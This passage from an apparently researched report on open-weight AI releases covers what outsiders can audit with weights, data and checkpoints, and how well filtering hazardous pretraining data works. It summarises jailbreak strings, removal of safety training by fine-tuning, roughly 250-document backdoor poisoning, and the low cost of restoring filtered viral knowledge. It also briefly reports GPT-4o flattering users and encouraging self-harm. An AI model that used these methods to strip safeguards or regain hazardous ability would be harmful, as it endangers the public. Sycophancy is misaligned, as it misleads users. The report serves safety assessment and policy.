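Z.ai met the first two conditions but allowed too little time for the third. Anthropic's approach gave defenders about ten times as long, but the ledger suggests that maintainers still fixed only a small share of the flaws they knew about. Fraud and fake sexual images have no equivalent of a patch, so a delay mostly postpones the harm.

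A developer could tie a model's release to repairs instead of a fixed date. Z.ai already keeps a ledger of flaws, and could promise to publish its next model's weights once maintainers have fixed three-quarters of the serious ones, with a final deadline so that one slow project could not block the release. If maintainers fixed half of the remaining flaws every 60 days, reaching three-quarters would take about four months.

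Developers can also help speed up repairs. In the formula, halving the patching time has the same effect as doubling the delay. Z.ai's Open Source Shield programme, which audits selected open-source projects and gives defenders access to its models, could help if it produces fixes as well as reports. Repairs that users have already installed still protect them if a competitor cuts the delay short by publishing an equally capable model.

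## What outsiders can find with weights, with data and with code

Outside assessors needed only a working copy of GLM-5.3 to describe its hacking skills in detail, although Z.ai had kept the training data and code private. Other flaws leave little trace in the weights. Nobody can tell from a finished model how many people's passports its training set contained, or which stage of training made it biased.

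| Least access needed | What an outsider can find | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Harmful or flattering answers; ways around refusals; some memorised text | GPT-4o's excessive flattery |
| Weights | How easily safeguards come off; how dangerous the model can become; how it works inside | The shallowness of refusal training |
| Weights plus data | Leaked test questions; how much the model copies, and from where; planted documents | Test puzzles in Olmo 3's training data |
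| Weights plus code and checkpoints, usually with data | When a behaviour appeared; which step of training caused it | Gender bias in Pythia |

An outsider who only wants to know whether a dataset contains illegal or private material needs the data but not the weights.

### Outputs only

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Outside evaluations found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version, as Casper and colleagues recount. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) reports that researchers have also got ChatGPT to repeat memorised training text, including personal information.

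Testing a model's outputs can reveal a flaw but can't rule one out, because testers may not have tried the prompt that triggers it. The developer can also change or withdraw a hosted model while people are studying it. Michaelov and colleagues therefore advise researchers to use an open-weight model whenever they can. They also want reviewers to check whether a study of a closed model used a version that stays the same.

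### What the weights add

Thinking Machines lists three discoveries about refusals that it says researchers could make only because they had open weights:

- Researchers can calculate strings of text that stop a model from refusing a harmful request.
- Whether a model refuses depends largely on a single pattern in its internal activity.
- Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

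These discoveries help explain why safeguards can be removed so easily, and some of this work also applied to closed models. In 2023, text strings that researchers had calculated on open models also worked on ChatGPT and other hosted chatbots. Another team removed the safety training from a closed model through its developer's fine-tuning service, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The second result suggests Thinking Machines slightly overstates its case, since hosted fine-tuning was enough to show that refusals can be removed, though not why. Both results concern only the safety training, and a hosted model can also have filters.

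Weights also let outsiders do the worst-case testing that a developer has skipped. DeepSeek reported no safety evaluations for its R1 model, according to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which offers software for testing an open-weight model as released and with its safeguards under attack. Casper and colleagues warn that such tests cover only part of what an attacker could try. Most tests use fine-tuning, but compressing a model, trimming it or merging it with another can also weaken its safeguards, and a defence that survives one of these methods may fail against another. A model can therefore become at least as dangerous as an outside test shows, and possibly more so.

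Research on a model's inner workings needs the weights too. R1's release let independent researchers study a model close to the frontier, which would otherwise have required a developer's permission. Researchers can also compare sets of weights to work out which models descend from which, and to test whether two developers trained their models separately. These methods don't yet work on models made by averaging several others.

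None of this work requires the training data. Publishing the weights gives outsiders most of what they need to assess how much harm a model could do, which is the most important question in a decision about release.

### How Stanford researchers checked LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a public list of links to captioned images, is the clearest case of outsiders finding something they could have found only in the data. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION, the non-profit that compiled the list, had filtered out what illegal material it could. As early as 2021, its leaders had discussed the risk that some would remain, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*.

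David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory told Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that his team began work in about September 2023. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) summarises the method. The team compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse images, using one kind of fingerprint that identifies exact copies and another, PhotoDNA, that still matches after small changes. The team then searched for images that resembled the matches and used classifiers to pick out further candidates.

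According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported links to the suspected images to child-protection organisations in the United States and Canada, and the Canadian organisation confirmed matches where it could. Nobody on the research team viewed the abuse images. Outside experts validated 1,008 of the 3,226 suspected images.

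The team needed the whole index. Only 1,008 of its 5.8 billion links were of this kind, so a random sample of 0.1% would have contained about one on average and had a 36% chance of containing none. A developer that published a small sample of its data, as OpenAI did with WebText, could in good faith release a sample with no such links from a dataset that contained them.

LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December 2023. LAION (2024) complains that it heard of the findings from a Bloomberg journalist the day before, although Stanford had known of the problem for weeks or months. It then compared the index with 16.2 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations, removed 2,236 links, including all 1,008 that the experts had validated, and published a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION thinks most of the other removed links no longer worked.

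LAION could do this without opening any of the images because it had calculated a fingerprint for each one in March 2023, to defend against the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues had described. Publication also let others examine the dataset. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to images that might reveal private information about children, and LAION removed them all, though it could confirm only some.

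LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the links to abuse images, but that holds only for images its partners already knew about, so others could remain. LAION also could not clean the copies people had downloaded. It gave their owners a way to find and delete the suspect entries, but had to rely on them to use it.

Amazon's case shows what can happen when training data is private. In 2025 the company scanned its data, removed what appeared to be known child sexual abuse images before training, and sent hundreds of thousands of reports to the US clearinghouse for such material. The reports included almost no information about where the images came from, and the clearinghouse called them "inactionable", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI* (2026). Amazon said it lacked those details because it had obtained the data from external sources. It also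 said its cautious scanning produces many false alarms.

The missing details also misled the public. According to a calculation in a post from Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, Amazon's matches made up at least 78% of the reports that companies marked as involving generative AI in the first half of 2025. None of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated images, but people had taken the total as evidence that such images were flooding the internet.

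Secrecy was only part of the problem, since Google and OpenAI also keep their data private, and the clearinghouse said that companies other than Amazon had supplied useful details. Amazon also removed the images before training, whereas LAION had published links to them. But outsiders could check LAION's figures, trace the images and correct the dataset, while for Amazon's data they have to rely on what the company tells them.

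### Leaked test questions

If a model's training data included a test's questions, its score may overstate its ability. Outsiders who have the data can search it for those questions.

The simplest search looks for identical or nearly identical wording. The developers of the FLUX training corpus screened 62 million documents against nine common tests. *FLUX* (2026) reports that 243 documents, about four in a million, contained test material, and calls this negligible. But the effect on a test score depends on how much of the test leaked, not on the share of the corpus affected, and 117 documents contained 322 matches with questions from MMLU, a popular test of general knowledge.

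A search for identical wording also misses rephrased questions, so *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched Olmo 3's data by meaning. The search covered all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data. A program converted each test question and document into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings, and the researchers reviewed the closest pairs. They found nothing resembling the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems, but they found word-for-word copies of several puzzles from another test, ZebraLogic.

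Readers of Olmo 3's results now have a reason to discount its ZebraLogic score and somewhat less reason to doubt its MuSR score, though a 1% sample could easily miss a few copies. For a weights-only model, outsiders would have to guess, though they can sometimes guess well. Irregular noticed GLM-5.3 drawing on memorised code because the original programs were public. The same uncertainty affects safety tests, since a model could have learned the expected answers to those too.

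### Private text

Hong and colleagues audited DataComp CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion images with captions. They downloaded a random 0.1%, used software to flag possible personal information, and checked the flagged items by hand because many were false alarms. They found credit card and passport numbers, and estimated that the full dataset includes at least 136,000 images of résumés.

Hong and colleagues also tested one of the dataset's safeguards, a face-blurring program supplied by its compilers, and estimated that it misses at least 100 million images of real faces. Many developers say they have removed personal information from their training data, but outsiders can measure how well the removal worked only if they can see the data that remains.

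Sampling worked here because the material was common. Each item in a 0.1% sample represents about a thousand in the full dataset, so the sample gives a reasonable estimate for résumés but would have been nearly useless for the rarer abuse images in LAION-5B.

Checking whether a model repeats private text from its training data requires both the model and the data. A model can generate a plausible name and telephone number that never appeared in training, so an examiner without the data may be unable to tell a leak from an invention.

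### Tracing an answer to its sources

The Allen Institute for AI has built a tool that lets anyone compare an OLMo model's answers with its training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it works:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the longest and most unusual of these, up to 5% of the number of tokens in the answer. For a typical answer of 458 tokens, that is 23 stretches.
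3. It fetches up to ten documents containing each stretch.
4. It merges overlapping results and ranks the documents by their relevance to the conversation.

The largest OLMo 2 model was trained on 3.2 billion documents with 4.6 trillion tokens. Reading through them for each answer would take far too long, so the team sorted every position in the text alphabetically in advance. The program can then look up a phrase much as a person looks up a word in a dictionary, and the search takes about 4.5 seconds.

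Users can click through from a claim to the page it resembles and judge whether that page is reliable. In one example, a step in the model's solution to a competition maths problem exactly matched text in its post-training data. However, the documents the tool finds are often only loosely relevant. A human judge gave the top document an average relevance score of 1.90 on a scale from 0 to 3 in an early version of the tool.

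Liu and colleagues warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer. The tool can also miss a real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks the match, so the tool did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on snippets longer than 15 tokens.

Even with these limits, researchers can use the tool to study how much a model copies. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied it to OLMo 2's moral judgements in several languages. Little of the text matched the training data. Of the matching text, 86% was in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and about 1% in its decision. This suggests that the model was not copying its decisions from the training data, although decisions are so short that they could not have contributed much of the matching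 text.

### Planted documents

Souly and colleagues needed only about 250 documents to plant a hidden trigger in a model. An outsider with the weights may never discover the trigger, because the model can behave normally until the trigger appears in its input.

Planted documents are hard to spot even with access to the training data. If an attacker had planted 250 among OLMo 2's 3.2 billion documents, a random 1% sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one, but the examiner would have to recognise two or three bad documents among 32 million. The data would help much more once somebody had noticed the model behaving strangely. A search for the trigger phrase could then find all 250 documents and the sites that hosted them, and other developers could check whether they had used the same pages.

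### Checkpoints and training code

With checkpoints, an outsider can run the same test on copies of a model saved during training and see when a behaviour appeared. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each Pythia model, and its 2023 Pythia report describes three studies that used them.

One study found that its models were about as likely to memorise a passage that appeared early in training as one that appeared late, so a developer cannot protect private text just by choosing when to train on it. Another found that, about 45% of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion weights began to do better on questions whose terms appear often in the training data. Smaller models largely lacked this effect.

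The third study tested whether the pronouns in training data affect gender stereotyping in a model. The team went back to a late checkpoint, changed masculine pronouns to feminine ones in the remaining training data, and finished the training again. The new models scored lower on tests of gender stereotyping. Comparing finished models from different developers could not have isolated the effect of the pronouns, because such models differ in many other ways.

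An experiment like this requires the checkpoint, the data in its original order and the training code. Starting from a checkpoint near the end of training is far cheaper than starting again. Ettinger and colleagues give a cost of $2.75 million for their larger Olmo 3 reasoning model, so repeating the last 7% of the work would cost about $190,000. That is still too much for many university groups, but some could afford it.

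Outsiders can also learn a good deal from weights saved at just two points in training. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. For some of the questions used in that training, the model's probability of producing the question rose a millionfold, from about 10^−11 to 10^−5. Researchers had not expected reinforcement learning to make a model memorise its questions, since it rewards good answers and does not train the model to repeat the questions.

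The same team found that OLMo 2 was much more likely to memorise a post-training example if similar examples had appeared earlier in training. They could see this only because the Allen Institute had published the data for every stage of training. Someone with only the post-training data might have attributed the memorisation to the wrong stage.

### How much the weights reveal about the data

If outsiders could work out the training data from the weights, withholding the data would do little to limit their scrutiny. Three recent studies show how far this is possible.

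Barbero and colleagues prompted OLMo 2 with just the marker that opens a user's turn, which the model had seen only in post-training. The model responded by making up a question and an answer. The researchers repeated this a million times and compared the results with the 939,000 real examples from the first stage of post-training. Almost none matched in wording, but at least ten times as many matched in meaning. One generated maths problem had the same question and correct answer as a real one, but different wrong options.

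They then trained a smaller OLMo 2 model on about 930,000 of these generated examples. It matched a model trained on the real data on general knowledge (both scored 61%) and did better on school maths (78% against 74%), but it did worse at following precise instructions (50% against 66%).

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for substitute training data on the web. Their method needs the weights before and after fine-tuning. It calculates how training on each candidate document would change the original weights, then picks a set of documents whose combined changes point towards the final weights. The table gives the accuracy of models trained on 1,000 documents chosen this way.

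| Task | 1,000 random documents | 1,000 chosen documents | The real training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Sorting encyclopaedia entries | 40% | 60% | 88% |
| Judging film reviews | 55% | 64% | 81% |

The third study, *WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), estimates the mix of sources instead of finding documents. The researchers fine-tuned small models on known mixtures and tried to recover the proportions. Their best estimates were off by an average of about 5 percentage points for BERT, an older language model, and 10 for the smallest GPT-2, compared with 15 for guessing equal shares. The method also needs examples from every source the developer might have used, so it cannot reveal a source that nobody suspected.

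These methods are more useful for copying a model than for auditing it. Someone building a similar model needs data that works as well as the original, which Barbero and colleagues came close to producing, while an auditor needs to know what the original contained. The documents Morris and colleagues chose greatly improved a Llama model, but by the team's own measure they were hardly more similar to the real data than randomly chosen ones were (a distance of 1.329 against 1.331). In that test, the collection they chose from was already similar to the real data, which left little room for improvement.

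The studies also deal mainly with fine-tuning and post-training, whereas most personal, copyrighted and illegal material enters during pretraining. The weights cannot hold all of the pretraining text. OLMo 2's pretraining data takes up 22.4 terabytes, roughly 860 times as much as the 13-billion-weight model, which takes up about 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. A model may reproduce a passage that appeared many times in its training data, but its failure to reproduce a document is no evidence that the document was absent.

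Withholding post-training data gives a developer less protection from copying than it might expect, and still keeps auditors from checking most of what they want to check. Barbero and colleagues could measure their success only because OLMo 2's data is public, and they describe needing models with public data as a significant constraint on their work.

### Summaries and search tools

A developer can disclose something about its training data without publishing all of it. It can publish a summary, as EU and Californian law require, or offer a search tool such as OLMoTrace. Liu and colleagues point out that any company can run OLMoTrace on data it holds.

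| What an outsider wants to know | Published summary | Search tool | Full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the developer use this website? | Sometimes | Usually, if results show addresses | Yes |
| Is this exact passage in the data? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is a reworded test question in it? | No | Only if the tool searches by meaning | Yes |
| Roughly how many résumés does it contain? | No | Hardly | Yes, by sampling |
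| Would the flaw disappear without this material? | No | No | Yes, with the code and enough chips |

A search tool would settle many disputes about single documents. It would have been of little use to Thiel's team unless it accepted image fingerprints. Users would also have to trust that the developer had indexed everything. A tool that displays its sources also gradually reveals the data. OLMoTrace shows up to 500 tokens around a match, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it makes private and copyrighted text easier to find.

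In principle, a developer could use cryptography to prove, without revealing its training data, that the data excludes certain material. Casper and colleagues report that such a proof for a large model would currently take far too much computing. For now, the closest substitute for publishing the data is to let a private auditor search all of it under a confidentiality agreement.

### Weaker models, more questions

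Fully open models allow the widest range of studies, but they are usually weaker than the best weights-only models, so their flaws may not be the ones that matter most. Researchers learn little about how to stop a model from writing working attacks on software by studying one that is too weak to write them. The recent government assessments of cyber skills concentrated on Chinese weights-only models for that reason.

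How well a finding from smaller models applies to larger ones depends on the flaw. The number of planted documents that Souly and colleagues needed barely changed with model size, which is some reason to expect the same of models larger than those they tested. But anyone who tested only the smaller models in the Pythia study of word frequency would have missed the effect.

Counts of safety papers don't show how much researchers rely on published data. Bucknall and Trager's count does not separate fully open models from weights-only ones, and it predates the OLMo family. Most of what outsiders have learned about refusals and dangerous abilities came from models such as Llama, whose training data is private. Studies of leaked tests, copying and memorisation needed published training data, so they used OLMo and a few other models.

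Researchers can partly make up for the weaker abilities of fully open models by developing a method on one, where they can check the results, and then applying it to a stronger model. When Barbero and colleagues tried their opening marker on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, the model produced a programmer's question about an error message and a maths problem with the reasoning written out. Both looked like post-training examples, but the researchers couldn't confirm this without Alibaba's data.

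## Removing hazardous data before training

Anyone who downloads a model's weights gets any dangerous knowledge the model learned in training, even if the training data is kept secret. A developer can instead remove hazardous text from the data before training, which is called data filtering. Anyone who wants to misuse the published weights then has to supply the missing knowledge. After filtering, the developer can either publish the remaining data or keep it private.

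### How filtering works

The most detailed public test is by researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford: O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They worked in five steps:

1. Choose what to remove. The team targeted biological knowledge related to weapons. To measure it they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions that experts designed to be close to dangerous knowledge but harmless in themselves.
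2. Search for keywords. A language model drew up a list of terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, and a simple program looked for those terms in every training document. About 92% of the documents passed without further checks.
3. Classify the rest. Words such as "pathogen" also appear in news stories and health advice. A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, therefore judged which of the flagged documents really concerned the hazardous subject.
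4. Train the model. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of filtered text, and a comparison model on the same amount of unfiltered text.
5. Test the model, then attack it. The attack was adversarial fine-tuning, which here means further training on the removed subject to see how quickly the knowledge comes back.

Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. A model can do well on multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. On WMDP-Bio, always picking the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing would score 25%. The team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone and added a test in which the model had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

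For an open-weight model, test results after an attempt to restore hazardous knowledge matter more than the first test results. An attacker can quickly recover knowledge that was only suppressed, but has to teach the model a subject it never learned.

### What *Deep Ignorance* found

The team tried two filters. The stronger one skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the keywords, which were 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. The weaker one used the classifier in the final phase only, and removed 4.96% of the documents there, because the classifier cleared nearly half of those the keywords had flagged.

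O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text.

| Test | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Knew much less than the unfiltered model | Knew slightly less still |
| Judging each answer separately | Close to guessing | Slightly above the filtered models |
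| Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia text | Knowledge stayed low | Knowledge returned quickly |
| Fine-tuning on the hazardous subject | Substantial resistance for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens | Gave way at least ten times sooner |
| A passage containing the answer, supplied with the question | Answered well | Often failed to use the passage |
| Fine-tuning and a supplied passage together | Failed | Failed |

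The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology. The team warns that removing so many documents could have effects that standard tests miss. The team also tried teaching the models false information about the subject, but this did not help and often improved their scores on the hazardous questions.

These models were fairly weak and had not been trained as assistants. The keyword list and the test questions came from the same project, so the filter matched the test unusually closely. A filter for a broader or vaguer set of dangers would probably be less accurate.

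The ten-thousand-step attack also required relatively little training, using about one token for every 1,800 in the original training. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100 in computing if the attacker already had a suitable dataset. The dataset may cost more. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and suggest that good fine-tuning data could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require expert help.

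This adds to the case for keeping the removed documents private, since publishing them as an organized collection would spare an attacker the most demanding part of the work. The case is stronger when the filter is precise, because a crude filter also removes a lot of ordinary biology.

### Larger models and other subjects

Several later studies examined how the effect of filtering changes with model size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Models that small learn too little about weapons for filtering to show an effect, so they removed medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in and tried to preserve knowledge of biology.

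One study compared removing whole documents with token filtering, which removes only the medical words and phrases inside them. Token filtering did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology for the same loss of medical knowledge. At the largest model size, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Both gaps grew with model size.

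Token filtering also made it easier to teach a model to refuse. After refusal training, token-filtered models refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. Models with document filtering tended to refuse both. This eases the worry that a model must understand a danger to avoid it, at least where the developer is willing to have the model refuse the whole subject.

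The results on fine-tuning were more modest. The largest model with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many tokens to learn the targeted knowledge as one treated with a leading "unlearning" method, which tries to erase knowledge after pretraining. With token filtering, it needed up to 13 times as many. O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage for document filtering, but they tested a different subject and compared filtering with a different method, so the studies don't directly conflict.

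Maiwald and colleagues report that *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) found the same growth with size in language models of 50 million to 5 billion weights. The paper is part of a line of work that tries to confine hazardous knowledge to a separable part of the model during training. A developer could then publish the model without that part and offer the complete version to vetted users through structured access. Ordinary filtering produces only a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge, which is a loss to people who need that knowledge for medicine or defence.

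None of these studies used a language model larger than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss, the best-known case with a larger model, seems to have been ineffective. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls changes to pretraining data an effective way to limit dangerous knowledge, but notes that experiments are expensive, prone to error and slow to give results. A developer may not discover that its filter failed until the end of a long training run.

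### Evo 2, a fully open model with a gap in its data

Developers can filter their training data and still publish it, as they did with the DNA model Evo 2. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues describe two versions, with 7 billion and 40 billion weights, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*. The larger one was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens of genetic sequence. The developers published the weights, the training code and the dataset, OpenGenome2, which excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants.

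Their own checks suggested that excluding the data had worked. The model was poor at predicting the genetic sequences of such viruses, and its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses were unrelated to the measured effects. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a March 2026 update from the model's main developer, reports that tests of what the model would generate for dangerous viral proteins gave "effectively random" results. By then people had downloaded the dataset more than 48,000 times.

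Two teams then tested whether fine-tuning the smaller version of the model could make up for the excluded data. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, trained it on publicly available sequences of the excluded kind. On one prediction task relevant to misuse, involving a virus the model had never seen, its score rose from chance level to 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An existing specialised tool scored 0.8. The team had to shorten the stretches of DNA the model could read, so the result may understate what a better-equipped group could do.

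*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning quickly restored Evo 2's performance on close relatives of the viruses in the fine-tuning data, but worked much less well across wider biological groups. Some relevant information was also present in the model's internal states before any fine-tuning. To judge what counted as recovery, the team compared the results with those for harmless sequences from Evo 2's published training data, which it could not have done if the developers had released only the weights.

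The model may have picked up this information from related data. *ViroBench* (2026), a set of tests on classifying viruses, found that the larger Evo 2 rivalled models trained specifically on viral data. Another model did well with no viral sequences in its training set, perhaps because the genomes of other organisms contain remnants of old viruses. These results show that removing a category of data does not remove everything a model can learn about it, although classifying viruses is far from designing one.

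Neither fine-tuning study could measure how well Evo 2 would have performed without filtering, because nobody has trained an unfiltered version. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training protein models in pairs, one with viral proteins and one without, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. Filtering reduced performance more in the larger models, because the unfiltered ones improved faster as they grew. When predicting the effects of viral mutations, the largest filtered models gained only about 36% of the improvement that unfiltered models gained from greater size, but they gained nearly all of it for other proteins.

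Fine-tuning on the removed data then restored almost all of the lost performance. The table shows the team's estimates of the computing needed, converted to dollars at the team's rate of $4 per chip-hour.

| Weights in the model | Cost of restoring its ability to predict viral proteins |
|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Less than $0.15 |
| 150 million | About $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | About $14 to $15 |
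| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

If the cost kept growing in proportion to size, restoring a model 100 times larger than the biggest one here would cost up to about $8,000. The cost grew faster than that between 150 million and 650 million weights, so the true figure for a very large model could be much higher. As a share of their original training, larger protein models needed more fine-tuning to recover, while Rathi and Radford's larger language models needed less. These shares aren't directly comparable, because the protein models all trained on the same amount of data, but the larger language models trained on more data than the smaller ones.

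These biological models are easy to restore partly because the missing data is public. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* concludes that filtering in such cases slows or deters adversaries but doesn't block them, and that language models could help people with the fine-tuning. In Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who worked on Evo 2 and on one of its tests, argues that legitimate researchers should have access to the most sensitive data but that nobody should post it for anonymous download. Results from Maiwald and colleagues give Pannu's argument some support, because their models mostly failed to learn about a family of viruses from data on other families, so an attacker would need data on the right family.

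### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use hazardous information that someone gives it, as O'Brien and colleagues found when they supplied passages to the models they tested. They point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it without the model, so the model would add little. This is a good answer when the danger lies in a single fact, but it is less reassuring when a model is useful because it can combine many papers and apply them to a problem.

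Fine-tuning will also defeat filtering if the attacker has enough money. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it assumed an attacker with at least $1 million for computing, for whom even tens of thousands of dollars for data would be a modest expense. Filtering protects better against people who can download and run a model but cannot assemble specialist data, unless someone else restores the missing knowledge and publishes the retrained model.

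Thinking Machines suggests that much hazardous biology consists of specific experimental findings that a model has to read somewhere, so developers could remove them without harming general intelligence. The company admits that a capable model might work out what its developer removed. Hacking is harder to filter out because it draws on ordinary programming skill rather than particular documents. Casper and colleagues list it among the abilities that may be too closely tied to useful ones for filtering to separate.

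GLM-5.3, a model from Z.ai, got better at attacking software through post-training alone, so filtering its pretraining text would not have removed the source of those gains. The skill did not appear by itself, because Z.ai trained the model to find flaws. But it shows that a model that is good at programming can learn much of what else it needs to attack software through practice, and a well-funded attacker could provide that practice. A developer who tried to prevent this by filtering might have to remove so much material about code that the model became a poor programmer.

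Filtering is also a poor way to change how a model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that it works better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrow behaviours. Models whose developers filtered out toxic text have sometimes been easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies because a model needs no rare facts to insult someone, and may need to have seen insults to recognise and avoid them.

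### How outsiders can check a filtering claim

If a developer publishes a model's weights and says that it removed hazardous biology from the training data, an outsider can question the model, fine-tune it on the subject, and check whether it learns more slowly than a similar unfiltered model. If it does, it probably lacked the knowledge before fine-tuning. Whether it lacked that knowledge is the most important thing to know about the risk, and testing this requires only the weights and suitable test data.

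Outsiders still can't tell what else the developer removed. *Position* (2026), which discusses the misuse of safety techniques, warns that the same tools can be used for censorship. Developers can use a keyword filter to remove text about a historical event, or a classifier to remove text that expresses a particular point of view. Filtering a public dataset can spread the omission to other developers' models without their knowledge. A user might notice that a model can't answer questions about an event, but couldn't tell whether the developer had removed the material deliberately or the filter had caught it by mistake.

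An outsider also cannot tell how well the filter would work elsewhere. A filter might catch English documents but miss the same material in other languages, and testers would discover this only if they thought to ask in those languages. O'Brien and colleagues found that none of the leading developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details.

A developer has three main choices about the data:

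| Choice | What outsiders can check | What it could give a misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the filtered corpus but not the removed part | Hazardous text that the filter missed, and everything the model did learn from | Any hazardous text that remains, and sometimes a way to work out what is missing |
| Show both parts to auditors | Missed material and wrongly removed material, though the public has to trust the auditors | Nothing, unless someone leaks the data |
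| Publish neither | Only how the model behaves | Nothing |

Evo 2 is the clearest example of publishing the filtered corpus. Anyone can search its training data, OpenGenome2, for sequences the filter should have removed. O'Brien and colleagues similarly published their models, data and filtering code but withheld the documents they had removed. They released both filtered and unfiltered models, so others can study the filter's effect without seeing those documents.

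Withholding the removed documents protects them only if people cannot reconstruct them. If the original text comes from a public collection, anyone can compare it with the filtered version and see what is missing. This helps honest examiners look for censorship, but it also helps attackers find the hazardous documents. Publishing digital fingerprints of the removed documents instead would also help attackers, who could match the fingerprints against public web pages. If the developer's sources are private, the removed documents are much safer, but outsiders cannot check them.

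Auditors could read a random sample of about 1,100 removed documents to estimate what share the filter removed by mistake. The estimate would be within 3 percentage points of the true share 95% of the time. Hazardous documents that the filter missed are harder to find. If one in 100,000 of the remaining documents were hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 would have less than a 10% chance of including any. Auditors would have to search the remaining documents by keyword and by meaning, preferably with a classifier the developer had not used.

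The UK AI Security Institute ranks data curation and full-access audits as two of the most important techniques for managing the risks of open-weight models. It describes audits in terms of access to the model, so auditors would also need access to the data to check a filter. They would need to be independent of the developer, especially if the developer was accused of removing material for political or commercial reasons.

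Researchers who show how to undo a safeguard can reasonably publish neither part. Maiwald and colleagues withheld their models, data and fine-tuning code, and Black and colleagues left some methods out of their paper. A developer that relies on filtering to justify a release is in a different position, because it is asking the public to accept a safety claim. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a commentary on biological models, argues that inaccessible datasets can create uncertainty about a model's abilities that outsiders cannot easily evaluate.

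Without releasing any text, even that developer could report the share of documents it removed, the filter's error rates in each language, and how much fine-tuning it took to restore the knowledge. It could also train two small models, one on data passed through the same filter and one on unfiltered data, and publish both. Since filtering seems to suppress more knowledge in larger models, the small pair would probably understate how much the filter kept out of the full model. The pair would be a less reliable guide to how easily an attacker could restore that knowledge.

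For a developer that can legally share its training data, the best choice is usually to publish the filtered corpus and show the removed part to independent auditors. The filtered corpus is of little use to someone trying to misuse the model, because most of the hazardous material is gone and fine-tuning the weights costs far less than retraining from the corpus. It gives people examining the model nearly everything they would get from a fully open release. A developer that cannot legally share its data can still let auditors see both parts. In either case, safety gives little reason to withhold anything from the public except the small hazardous portion.

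## Where the comparison with other dual-use fields breaks down

Computer security, biology and nuclear physics produce dual-use research, which people can use for good or harm. These fields had to decide what to publish long before AI developers did, and writers on AI often borrow from their rules. Thinking Machines compares giving defenders early access with reporting software flaws privately. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the need to protect a model's weights and research ideas with the need to protect nuclear weapon designs. Cryptography, by contrast, supplies a well-known argument for openness.

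| Case | What people withhold | From whom | For how long | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
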